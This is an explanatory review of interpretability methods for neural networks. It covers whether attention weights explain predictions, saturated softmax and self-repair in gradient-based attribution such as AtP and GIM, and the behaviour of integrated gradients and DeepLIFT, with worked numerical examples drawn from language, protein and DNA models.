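Gradients aren't a perfect standard, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge, and a long text contains many irrelevant words whose ranking by importance is mostly noise. But gradients and word removal usually agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, and noise alone would not explain that difference.

To test the second expectation, they kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, attention highlighted the word "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling this review's attention weights changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. For many texts, they found weights almost as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. The main exception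 was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words are decisive and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

Different attention weights can give the same result. If three words have values of 1, 2 and 3, the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a weighted sum of 2, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The first map highlights the middle word, and the second highlights the other two. Longer texts have more such combinations.

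Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently tested attention more directly. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and ran the final layer again. In one set of models that attended to the sentences of a document, erasing the highest weight changed the decision more often than erasing a random one. But in 84 to 90 per cent of documents, neither erasure changed the decision, partly because the sentences can be redundant. A question about sport, for example, may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

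They then erased weights one after another until the decision changed, and compared several orders. Erasing in order of attention usually took fewer erasures than erasing at random, but erasing in order of gradient did better. In ten of the 16 models that combined information across words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order for more than half of the documents. In the models without this step, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits the earlier result from Jain and Wallace, though the gradient order had an advantage in this test because gradients measure how the decision responds to a change in each weight, which is close to what erasing does.

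### The reply, and what survives it

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so weights inserted by hand may be ones that no trained model would produce. Jain and Wallace also searched separately for each text, which made alternative weights easy to find. The average film review in their data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights while keeping only one output steady. Wiegreffe and Pinter also wrote that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so the first explanation need not be false even if a second exists.

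"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. The simplest was to give every word the same weight and retrain the model. Results were scored with F1, which combines the share of findings that are correct with the share of true cases found and has a maximum of 1. For news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention hardly mattered for that task and a map of it could explain little. For the diabetes records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

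Next they trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. For patients without diabetes, the weights differed so much between runs that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable. For short sentences from film reviews, the weights were fairly stable.

The third test gave the weights to a simpler network that looks at each word on its own. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help it. The last test trained a rival model, or adversary, to make the same predictions as the original on every text but with weights as different as possible. Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the adversary's weights to the simpler network:

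| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, and the adversary's weights were much worse on three, so the attention weights are probably not meaningless. But the test shows only that the weights pick out words useful for the task, not that the original model's prediction depended on them.

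Wiegreffe and Pinter found the experiments on agreement with other measures convincing, so that objection still stands. Their reply also doesn't affect Serrano and Smith's erasure results, which don't rely on alternative explanations. It weakens the argument from alternative weights but doesn't refute it. The adversary's weights were not as far from the originals as those Jain and Wallace had found, but they still differed a lot. For film reviews, their average distance from the originals was 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.69, while F1 stayed at 0.906, as good as the original model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should make researchers cautious about treating a map as the one faithful account.

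The shuffling experiment is also still informative for a narrower question. If shuffling the weights leaves a prediction unchanged, we can conclude without retraining that the prediction did not depend on which words received the high weights. The experiment can't show that a different trained model would have had a different map.

### From BiLSTMs to transformers

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate mostly concerned networks with a single attention mechanism. It also describes a method for training models to put little weight on certain words while still relying on them. A word that looks faint on an attention map may therefore still have been used by the model.

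The results for transformers are similar, though less direct. Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025) mention a rough counterpart to the equal-weights test in *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design*. When researchers made the attention weights of language models independent of the input, performance on six benchmarks fell by only 8 per cent on average. Attention is still useful in this setting because fixed weights move information between positions, but the input-specific pattern shown in a map contributed less to these tasks than the map suggests.

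*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies language models told not to use a particular word. In the cases most prone to failure, the share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it did not. Attention to the words "do not" was 0.006 either way. These are averages over heads and layers, so a few heads may have behaved differently, but a map of the averages would look the same for success and failure.

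Attention is better at showing what a head usually does than why the model made one prediction. Bibal and colleagues describe heads in BERT that consistently link verbs to their objects or nouns to their determiners. Such descriptions summarise many inputs, and researchers can check them against grammar, but testing whether the output depends on a head requires removing it.

### Proteins, planted motifs and a blood test for ADHD

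Protein models have heads that specialise in a similar way. Hunklinger and Ferruz review a study that compared attention with known protein features. The match with pairs of amino acids that touch in the folded protein was strongest in the deepest layers. Attention also matched binding sites across most layers, but it matched chemical modifications in only a few heads. Other researchers used attention between an enzyme's active site and distant positions to predict where a molecule might bind and change the enzyme's activity. But in a model of how strongly drug-like compounds bind to proteins, attention alone was not good enough to interpret the predictions.

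The successes are good evidence that the weights contain biological information. But most of them are comparisons with known biology, so they have the same limits as the database matches in the previous section. Hunklinger and Ferruz likewise point out that the attention layers of a protein design model may capture a relationship that the model doesn't use to generate the sequence.

Artificial data can narrow this gap, because the researcher decides which patterns it contains. Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, planted pairs of motifs in random DNA and trained networks to recognise the sequences that contained them. Each of these sequences had three pairs, with 8 to 15 letters between the motifs in a pair. The other sequences had one to three single motifs, at least 40 letters apart. Jabeen and Ben-Hur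 then looked for pairs of motifs with unusually high attention between them.

Attention recovered planted pairs about as well as a slower method that combines attention with gradients. In the one comparison with exact figures in the text, accuracy was modest (F1 of 0.33). Adding a recurrent layer, which mixes neighbouring positions before the attention layer, raised F1 slightly to 0.36 and the network's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.96, so mixing doesn't always make attention harder to read. Adding more layers after the attention layer improved the predictions but made the recovered pairs slightly less accurate.

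The maps may have been faithful despite the low F1. Sequences with pairs contained six planted motifs and the others at most three, so a network could often tell the two kinds of sequence apart by counting motifs, without learning which motifs belong together. A faithful map of such a network would miss many of the planted pairs.

Jabeen and Ben-Hur also added a training penalty for spreading attention widely, which made the maps sparser and reduced false pairs. On human promoters, the penalty increased the number of pairs they found but lowered the basic network's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.79. There is no complete list of true pairs for real DNA, so a higher count may not be an improvement. Bibal and colleagues cite research on language models in which making attention sparser generally weakened its agreement with other explanation methods. A sparse map is easier to read, which makes it more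 plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

*Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* (Ali, 2026) provides the clearest example in recent biology of attention conflicting with other measures. Ali trained a graph attention network to tell from gene activity in blood whether a person had ADHD. The data came from 39 people with the diagnosis and 37 without, including 16 pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had ADHD. Genes were linked in the network if their activity was correlated or their proteins were known to interact, and the model used attention weights to combine information from each gene's neighbours.

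Ali ranked 475 genes by their average attention and compared this ranking with those from permutation importance and SHAP. Permutation importance measures how much the AUROC falls when a gene's activity is shuffled among the people, and SHAP estimates Shapley values for the model's output. Attention had negative rank correlations with both, −0.35 with permutation importance and −0.22 with SHAP. Among each method's top 100 genes, the correlations were −0.57 and −0.41. None of the 20 genes with the highest attention was in the top 20 of either of the other methods.

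The figures for the top 100 genes may be misleading, because selecting genes this way can by itself produce a negative correlation. A gene selected for ranking high on one list will often rank lower on the other. The figures for all 475 genes don't have this problem.

A more serious problem is that the model barely worked. Its AUROC was 0.644, and about a third of the models Ali trained on shuffled diagnoses did at least as well. Permutation importance measures a loss of accuracy, so it is a poor standard for a model with so little accuracy to lose. SHAP is more relevant to faithfulness here because it explains the model's output whether or not that output is correct. Permutation importance and SHAP agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.27.

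Even so, noise would tend to push the correlations towards zero, not below it, so they probably have a systematic cause. Ali suspects that attention followed the amount of RNA in the samples or the way the genes were connected. The second explanation is plausible because the weights that a gene gives its neighbours add up to 1. The average weight is therefore small when a gene has many neighbours, while shuffling that gene can disturb many others. Ranking the genes by their number of neighbours would be a simple test of this explanation.

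## Saturated attention

Some of the scores in the previous section multiplied an attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. To find which query, key or input letter made the weight large, a gradient method must also go back through the softmax that turned the attention scores into weights. The gradient can almost vanish there, even when the prediction depends heavily on where the head attends.

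"Saturated attention" can refer to two different problems. In the first, one position holds nearly all the weight and the softmax is flat, so a small change in a score barely changes the weights, though a large change would change them a lot. In the second, several positions hold the same information, so when one loses weight, the others take it over and the output stays the same. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair. Testing an attention map by replacing one part of the model avoids the first problem but not the second.

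### When the softmax is flat

Take a head with only two positions to attend to. The weight on the first one depends only on the gap between the two attention scores:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

The attention weight on one of two tokens is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function of the gap between their scores. Its slope is weight × (1 − weight), which is 0.25 when the scores are equal. At a gap of 8, the weight is 0.9997 and the slope is only 0.0003.

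Suppose a different input moves the gap from 8 to −2. The weight falls to 0.12, a change of −0.88. A gradient estimate of this change multiplies the slope at the starting point by the change in the gap, −10, and gives −0.003. That is about 260 times too small, because nearly all of the drop happens further along the curve, where it is steep.

The estimate can also be too large. If the two scores start out equal and the gap grows to 8, the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9997. The gradient estimate of this rise is 8 × 0.25 = 2, although no weight can exceed 1.

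The softmax curve is also flat where a position has almost no weight. A small weight α becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.0003, that is a rise of about 8, and the gradient doesn't show what would happen after a rise that large.

Queries have the same problem as keys. Although changing a query changes all of that position's scores at once, *Echo* (2026) proves that the derivative of a head's output with respect to its query shrinks towards zero as the attention weight concentrates on one position. Heads with the sharpest attention maps therefore tend to have the weakest gradients.

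Training can push heads into this state. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) describes how the query and key weight matrices can grow during training, which inflates the scores and flattens the softmax. The paper offers this as a plausible mechanism for unstable training but doesn't claim to prove it.

### Keys and queries that the gradient misses

The direct way to test a key or query is to replace it with its value from another input, run the rest of the model again and measure the change in the output. This ablation, called activation patching, takes a separate run for each part of the model tested. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons to test for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

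Attribution patching quickly approximates the effect of replacing each part's value. For each part, it multiplies the difference between the replacement value and the original value by the gradient at the original value. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to estimate the effect of every part. Researchers usually then test the parts with the highest estimates by actually replacing their values. This reveals which of those estimates were too high, but parts with wrongly low estimates are never tested.

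Kramár and colleagues looked for parts that the gradient misses in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. One prompt named the city Barcelona, and the model had to complete the country, Spain. They replaced the queries, keys, values and head outputs at each position, one at a time, with those from the same prompt using Beijing and China. They then ranked these components by the true effect of replacing them and compared this ranking with the one from the gradient.

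Many keys and queries with a large true effect ranked low by gradient. Replacing many of these also greatly changed an attention weight, which is consistent with a saturated softmax. Values and head outputs, whose gradients don't pass through their own head's softmax, had fewer pronounced misses.

### Recomputing the softmax

The repair follows from this diagnosis. Instead of approximating the whole path from the key or query to the output with a gradient, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest:

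estimate = Σ (new weight − old weight) × gradient with respect to that weight

In the two-position example, suppose the logit rises by 3 per unit of weight on the first position and by 1 per unit on the second. Moving the gap from 8 to −2 shifts 0.88 of the weight from the first to the second. The repaired estimate is −0.88 × 3 + 0.88 × 1 = −1.76, while the ordinary gradient estimate is −0.007.

Recomputing the weights separately for every key would be slow, but it is unnecessary because when only one key changes, its new weight follows the same sigmoid curve and the other weights keep their proportions to one another. For example, if the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, lowering the first score by 2 changes them to 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21. Done this way, the repair for all keys and queries together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

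On the Barcelona prompt, the repaired estimate identified many of the keys and queries that the original had missed. This is better evidence for a flat softmax than the changes in the attention weights alone, since the repair changes only how the estimate treats the softmax. Kramár and colleagues also found an unrelated failure, in which a part's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. They reduce this failure by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, and they call the method with both changes AtP\*.

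Their evidence comes from a handful of prompts and from Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared rankings and did not check how close the estimated effects came to the true ones. They recommend plain attribution patching for neurons on larger sets of prompts, because they measure a neuron after its own non-linear step, so no flat function immediately follows it.

Even when AtP\* recomputes the softmax exactly, it still approximates the rest of the network linearly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how later parts of the network respond to the replacement, and little from the shape of the function at the replaced part itself. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error on the five most important parts was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects.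 They replaced neurons and head outputs and did not test AtP\*, so their result is not evidence against recomputing the softmax for keys and queries, but it does mean that the corrected estimate can still be wrong.

Zhang and Wang propose adding a second-order term, which accounts for the function's curvature. This helps little on a flat stretch, where the curvature is also close to zero. For the move from 8 to −2, the corrected estimate of the change in weight is −0.02, still far from the actual −0.88. Their multi-step version splits the move into equal steps and corrects each one. With five steps it gives −0.95, which is much closer, because some steps begin on the steep part of the curve.

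### When another position takes over

Self-repair needs no flat softmax. Edin and colleagues show this by working out the gradient of a logit z with respect to the attention score aⱼ of position j. Let sⱼ be the weight of that position, and let gⱼ be the derivative of z with respect to this weight, which measures how fast the logit rises as position j gets more weight. Raising aⱼ increases sⱼ at the rate sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and decreases every other weight sₖ at the rate sⱼsₖ. The combined effect on the logit is

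∂z/∂aⱼ = gⱼ sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) − Σ gₖ sⱼ sₖ

where the sum runs over all other positions k. Since the weights add up to 1, the term 1 − sⱼ equals the sum of the other weights, and the expression simplifies to

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

This formula shows both failures. When the softmax is flat, either sⱼ or all the other weights are close to zero. Under self-repair, several weights can be large, but the differences gⱼ − gₖ between those positions are close to zero, so the logit gains about as much from more weight on position j as it loses from less weight on the others.

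In a real model the g values are rarely identical, and positions outside the group keep a little weight. Edin and colleagues prove that if all positions with a weight above some small threshold ε have the same g, the gradient for any of them is at most ε × sⱼ times the sum of the differences between gⱼ and the g of the remaining positions. The gradient therefore approaches zero as the leftover weights shrink.

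Their example has three positions with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. The zero stands for a tiny weight, since a softmax never gives exactly zero. Removing a score here means lowering it so far that its position gets no weight. The last two rows of the table are additions to their example:

| Change | Weights afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
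| Remove the first score | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Remove the second score | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Remove both scores | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Set the first weight to 0 without rescaling the others | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Set the first value to 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

Removing either score alone does not change the output, but removing both changes it completely. In a DNA model, the two positions could be two copies of the same motif. Attribution through the attention scores would then give neither copy any credit, even though the head relies on them. Attribution through the values would give each copy half the credit, as the last row suggests.

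The result of a test of attention weights therefore depends on whether the remaining weights can grow. The rescaling in Serrano and Smith's erasure tests has the same effect as removing a score, because it redistributes the erased weight to the other sentences. This may be one reason most of their single erasures left the decision unchanged.

Recomputing the softmax does not help with self-repair. The attention weights add up to 1 before and after a key is replaced, so their changes add up to 0. If weight moves only between positions with the same g, the repaired estimate is therefore g × 0 = 0. That estimate is correct, because replacing one key has no effect in this case, but it does not show that the model doesn't use the key.

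### How often it happens

Edin and colleagues searched for self-repair in language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, on tasks such as checking a claim against a document or judging the sentiment of a film review. They found it in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 instances per input depending on the model and data set.

Each case is one set of attention weights, meaning the weights that one head computes for one position. It had to pass three tests:

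1. At least one weight in the set is among the top 1 per cent in the model when ranked by gⱼ × sⱼ. This excludes heads that hardly affect the output.
2. At least two positions have a weight above 0.01.
3. The g values of those positions have a coefficient of variation below 0.1. This is their standard deviation divided by their average, so g values of 0.95, 1 and 1.05 would pass, but 0.8, 1 and 1.2 would not.

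These limits are arbitrary, and Edin and colleagues write that the limits serve only to produce a countable set of cases. Changing the third limit to 0.05 or 0.2 changed the number of cases but not the conclusion. The cases are only a small share of the sets a model computes. For a text of 336 tokens, a model with 16 layers and 32 heads per layer produces about 172,000 sets, so 1,200 cases would be about 0.7 per cent of them. The cases matter more than that share suggests, because the first test keeps only sets with some of the most important weights.

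The count shows that the conditions for self-repair are common, but not that the model behaves as the formula predicts. To test the prediction, Edin and colleagues removed each of the two largest scores separately, added the two effects, and compared the sum with the effect of removing both scores at once. For Llama-3.2 1B on the claim-checking task, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum. The pattern was similar for other models and data sets, and when they removed three scores instead of two.

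This is good evidence that testing scores one at a time underestimates them in these cases. But the cases were selected for having similar g values, so we can't infer how much such testing underestimates scores in general.

### Raising the temperature

Edin and colleagues compare self-repair to a firing squad, an analogy they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If two soldiers fire and either shot would kill, stopping one of them doesn't prevent the death, so neither seems responsible. Seeing their effect requires stopping both. A standard gradient corresponds to stopping one soldier, and the corrected gradient is meant to approximate stopping both.

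The repair changes only the backward pass, so the model's predictions stay the same. Before computing the gradient through the softmax, it divides all the scores by a temperature T greater than 1 and recomputes the weights, which shrinks the large weights and raises the small ones. Positions whose g differs from that of the redundant group then have more weight, so the differences in the formula no longer cancel.

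With scores of 8, 8 and 0, for example, the third position has a weight of only 0.0002, which rises to 0.009 at T = 2. If the values are again 1, 1 and 0, the formula gives the first score a gradient of 0.00008 with the original weights and 0.0045 with the flattened ones. Lowering both large scores from 8 to 0 would reduce the output by 0.33. The gradient estimates for the two scores add up to a drop of 0.001 with the original weights and 0.07 with the flattened ones. The repair helps a lot here but still misses most of the effect. In the real cases that Edin and colleagues plotted, it came closer to the joint effect than the standard gradient did.

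The choice of temperature has no theoretical basis. Edin and colleagues chose T = 2 based on results for one model on two data sets. They found that the best temperature differs between models and data sets and that very high temperatures make the explanations worse.

The raised temperature is part of a method called Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which changes the backward pass in two other ways. One concerns layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position to a standard spread. If an ablation removes one contribution, this rescaling amplifies the others and hides part of the effect. GIM avoids this by treating the scale as fixed.

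The other change concerns products of two quantities that depend on the same input, such as a query and a key. If the input is 3, the query is 4 × 3 = 12 and the key is 5 × 3 = 15, their product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the change once through the query and once through the key. GIM divides the gradient by two, which is exact when the input is replaced with zero, as here, but not in general. If the input drops from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100, while the ordinary estimate is 120 and the halved one is 60. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is also too crude for a part of the model that affects the query more than the key.

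Removing only the raised temperature from GIM usually worsened its explanations less than removing either of the other two changes. GIM led a benchmark for finding important parts until *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) overtook it, but that success is only weak evidence for the temperature repair itself.

The main caveat is that the temperature repair assumes any change to the input affects all the redundant scores together, which is why Edin and colleagues call it a "naive solution". If a change affects only one score, its effect is small and the repair overstates it. For example, a single mutation in a DNA sequence with two copies of a motif damages only one copy, so the standard gradient is the appropriate estimate of that mutation's effect. The joint effect is needed to test whether the model relies on the motif at all.

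Zhang and Wang provide a test of this distinction by using GIM to estimate the effect of replacing single heads, which is not its purpose. It did worse than the plain gradient on 12 of 13 tasks. On one task, where GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right name, the error on the most important heads rose from 18 to 55 per cent. They tested GIM as a whole, so the raised temperature may not be the main cause.

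### Telling the two apart

A gradient close to zero doesn't reveal which failure has occurred, or whether any has. The weights and the g values do. Most software that computes gradients can return g, since it is the gradient with respect to the attention weight, one step before the softmax on the way back. The table gives four invented heads with three positions each. The effects are changes in the logit, assuming that it changes in proportion to the weights:

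| Weights | g | Gradient for the first score | Remove the first score | Remove the first two scores | What is going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9997, 0.0003, 0 | 3, 1, 1 | 0.0007 | −2 | −2 | Flat softmax |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3, 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | Self-repair |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | It doesn't matter where the head attends |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3, 1, 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | Neither failure |

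In the first head, the weights alone give the answer, because sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) is close to zero. Replacing the key shows its importance if the replacement moves the score far enough. A replacement that lowers the gap only from 8 to 5 leaves the weight at 0.993, so the key still looks unimportant. A small effect is therefore hard to interpret without checking how much the attention weight changed.

Replacing part of a model's internal state can also switch on attention that the model would not have used for either the original input or the input that supplied the replacement. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied methods that copy one learned direction of the state from another input and reward a large change in the output. These methods often had a larger effect than copying the whole state, mostly by changing attention weights in later layers.

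The second and third heads look identical on an attention map, and in both, the positions that hold the weight have equal g values. The heads differ in the g of the third position, which would receive the weight if both redundant positions lost it. If that position would contribute just as much, where the head attends makes no difference, and the gradient of zero is right.

When g is not available, comparing the values gives a rough answer. Edin and colleagues describe self-repair as likely when the values point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. But cosine similarity ignores length, so if one value is three times as long as another, moving weight between them changes the output even if their cosine similarity is 1. Values that point in different directions can also have the same g if they differ only in ways that don't affect the logit in question.

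Both failures can occur in the same head. A head with weights of 0.98 and 0.015 and equal g values would count as self-repair in the test by Edin and colleagues, and its softmax is also fairly flat. Replacing the first key would have little effect, because the second position would take over much of its weight. So the model may still use a key even if replacing that key alone changes nothing. If two or more positions have similar g values, a reader should remove their scores together.

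Kramár and colleagues recommend a check for missed parts, but it would probably not find such a pair either. The check takes the parts whose estimated effects are low, replaces random subsets of them, and compares the effect of subsets that contain a given part with the effect of those that don't. Suppose two redundant parts have an effect of 1 when replaced together and none when replaced separately, and each part has a 0.01 probability of entering a subset. Only one in a hundred of the subsets that contain the first part would also contain the second, so the check would measure an average effect of about 0.01 for each part.

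Examining one attention head can't rule out redundancy elsewhere in the model. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that later parts of a model often compensate for a removed head, but only partly. *EAP-GP* (2025) deals with flat regions outside the softmax, where gradients are close to zero.

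## Reading a gradient attribution

Many maps of input letters or pixels come from gradients, so flat regions outside the softmax affect how these maps should be read. Four common methods use the gradient, or a substitute for it, in different ways, so a high score means something different in each.

### Four ways to score an input

Let F be the model's output, such as the logit for binding, and let xᵢ be one of its input numbers. A DNA model usually takes one-hot encoded input, which has four numbers per position, with a 1 for the letter that is there and a 0 for each of the other three.

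The plain gradient is the derivative of F with respect to xᵢ. Gradient times input multiplies this derivative by xᵢ. For one-hot encoded DNA, this keeps the gradient for the letter present at each position and sets the other three scores to 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that gradient times input amounts to comparing the input with all zeros. The product estimates how far F would fall if xᵢ went to 0, assuming the slope stayed the same.

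Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which makes the comparison explicit. The user chooses a starting point x′ that carries no signal, such as a black image. The method moves from x′ to x in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

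Here α runs from 0 at the starting point to 1 at the input. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, divides up the same difference without following a path. It runs the network on x and on a reference input x′, and records how much the activity of each unit changes. Where a unit turns u into v, the ratio of the two changes takes the place of the derivative:

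m = Δv / Δu

DeepLIFT combines these ratios backwards through the layers, as backpropagation does with derivatives, to get a ratio mᵢ for each input. It needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. The table gives the scores at x = 2, with 0 as the starting point:

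| Method | Formula | Question it answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂F/∂xᵢ | How fast does the output change if xᵢ changes very slightly? | 0 |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ | How far would the output fall if xᵢ went to 0 with the slope unchanged? | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient on the path | What is xᵢ's share of F(x) − F(x′) if all inputs change in step? | 1 |
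| DeepLIFT | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × mᵢ | What is that share if each unit divides its change in proportion to its inputs? | 1 |

Moving x from 0 to 2 changes the output by 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

A positive score can also mislead. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), with both inputs at 1. Either input alone is enough to produce an output of 1, as with two copies of a motif, so setting one to 0 doesn't change the output. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT still give each input a score of 0.5.

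How credit is divided among inputs is also partly a matter of convention. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, and their values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice "somewhat subjective". The choice matters for a network that detects two motifs together, and Shrikumar and colleagues added a second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, that credits both motifs.

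DeepLIFT has a drawback of its own, because its scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues use these two:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks give equal outputs for every input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT with the ratios above gives the same scores for the first network, but 2 and −1 for the second. This difference is a defect for a reader who wants to know which inputs the output depends on.

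### Flat stretches in real networks

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) looked for saturation in Inception, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The network labelled one photograph a reflex camera with a probability of 0.994, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability to 0.997, so the network didn't need them to identify the camera.

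They then dimmed 30 randomly chosen photographs step by step to black. For most of them, the probability had already levelled off at a fifth of full brightness. The logits and the activity of inner layers levelled off as well, so the final softmax can't be the only cause. They hypothesize that important inputs have useful gradients early in training, and that these gradients shrink once the network has learned to rely on those inputs.

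Integrated gradients handles the flat stretch in the example because the gradient there is 0. But in a network with many inputs, the output can stay level while the individual gradients remain large. Suppose that, as an image brightens, one pixel raises the logit at a rate of 3 and another lowers it at the same rate. The logit stays constant, but the first pixel's score keeps growing and the second's keeps falling.

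Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured the effect of saturation in three image networks, using 2,500 photographs. They split each path at the point where the logit had completed 90 per cent of its rise. In Inception-v3, this point came on average 28 per cent of the way along the path. Yet the absolute values of the scores from the flat remainder added up to about 2.5 times the total from the steep part. In the other two networks, the ratio was about 1.8. The complete map was also more similar to the map from the flat part (cosine similarity 0.88) than to the map from the steep part (0.63).

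Scores from the flat part aren't necessarily noise, since two inputs may really have opposite effects. Miglani and colleagues tested this by removing pixels once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up, then measuring the area between the two curves. An area of 0 would mean the order made no difference. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.28 with scores from the steep part, 0.16 with scores from the flat part and 0.25 with the complete scores. The flat part therefore contains some information, and leaving it out improved the ranking only modestly.

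Later variants of integrated gradients change the weights or the path. In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) multiply each gradient by the rate at which the logit is changing at that point on the path. On photographs, this did better than both ordinary integrated gradients and using only the steep part of the path, in tests that add or remove pixels. But the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with a baseline of 0, their formula gives 2, while the output changes by 1.

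Guided integrated gradients bends the path to avoid saturated stretches of it. According to *FRInGe* (2026), moving first along inputs with small derivatives helps the method do this. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes other variants that keep the intermediate points realistic by using a generative model, a network that produces realistic examples. One of these, *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, was tested on a model of how cells splice RNA.

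Averaging over several starting points can make saturation worse. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that averaging over starting points on the line between x′ and x gives more weight to gradients closer to the input, where the function is often flat. With starting points spread evenly between 0 and 2, the score in the example falls from 1 to 0.25.

### The starting point

With integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, an input xᵢ that equals its baseline value x′ᵢ always scores 0, because both methods multiply by the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ. A black object therefore scores 0 against a black baseline image, however much the network relies on it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a network output near zero.

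DNA has no obvious equivalent of a black image to use as a reference. On simulated DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results both with the background frequency of each letter at every position and with shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the scores over the copies. They advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against.

The choice can hide exactly what a reader is looking for. Take an invented network whose logit is simply the number of Gs and Cs, and a sequence that is 60 per cent G and C:

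| Starting point | Score of each G or C | Score of each A or T |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 for every letter | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shuffled copies of the sequence | 0.4 | −0.6 |

In the last row, the scores add up to 0 because the network uses only GC content, which shuffling doesn't change, so its output is the same for both sequences. A better way to test whether a network relies on composition is therefore to compare the sequence with ones of different composition.

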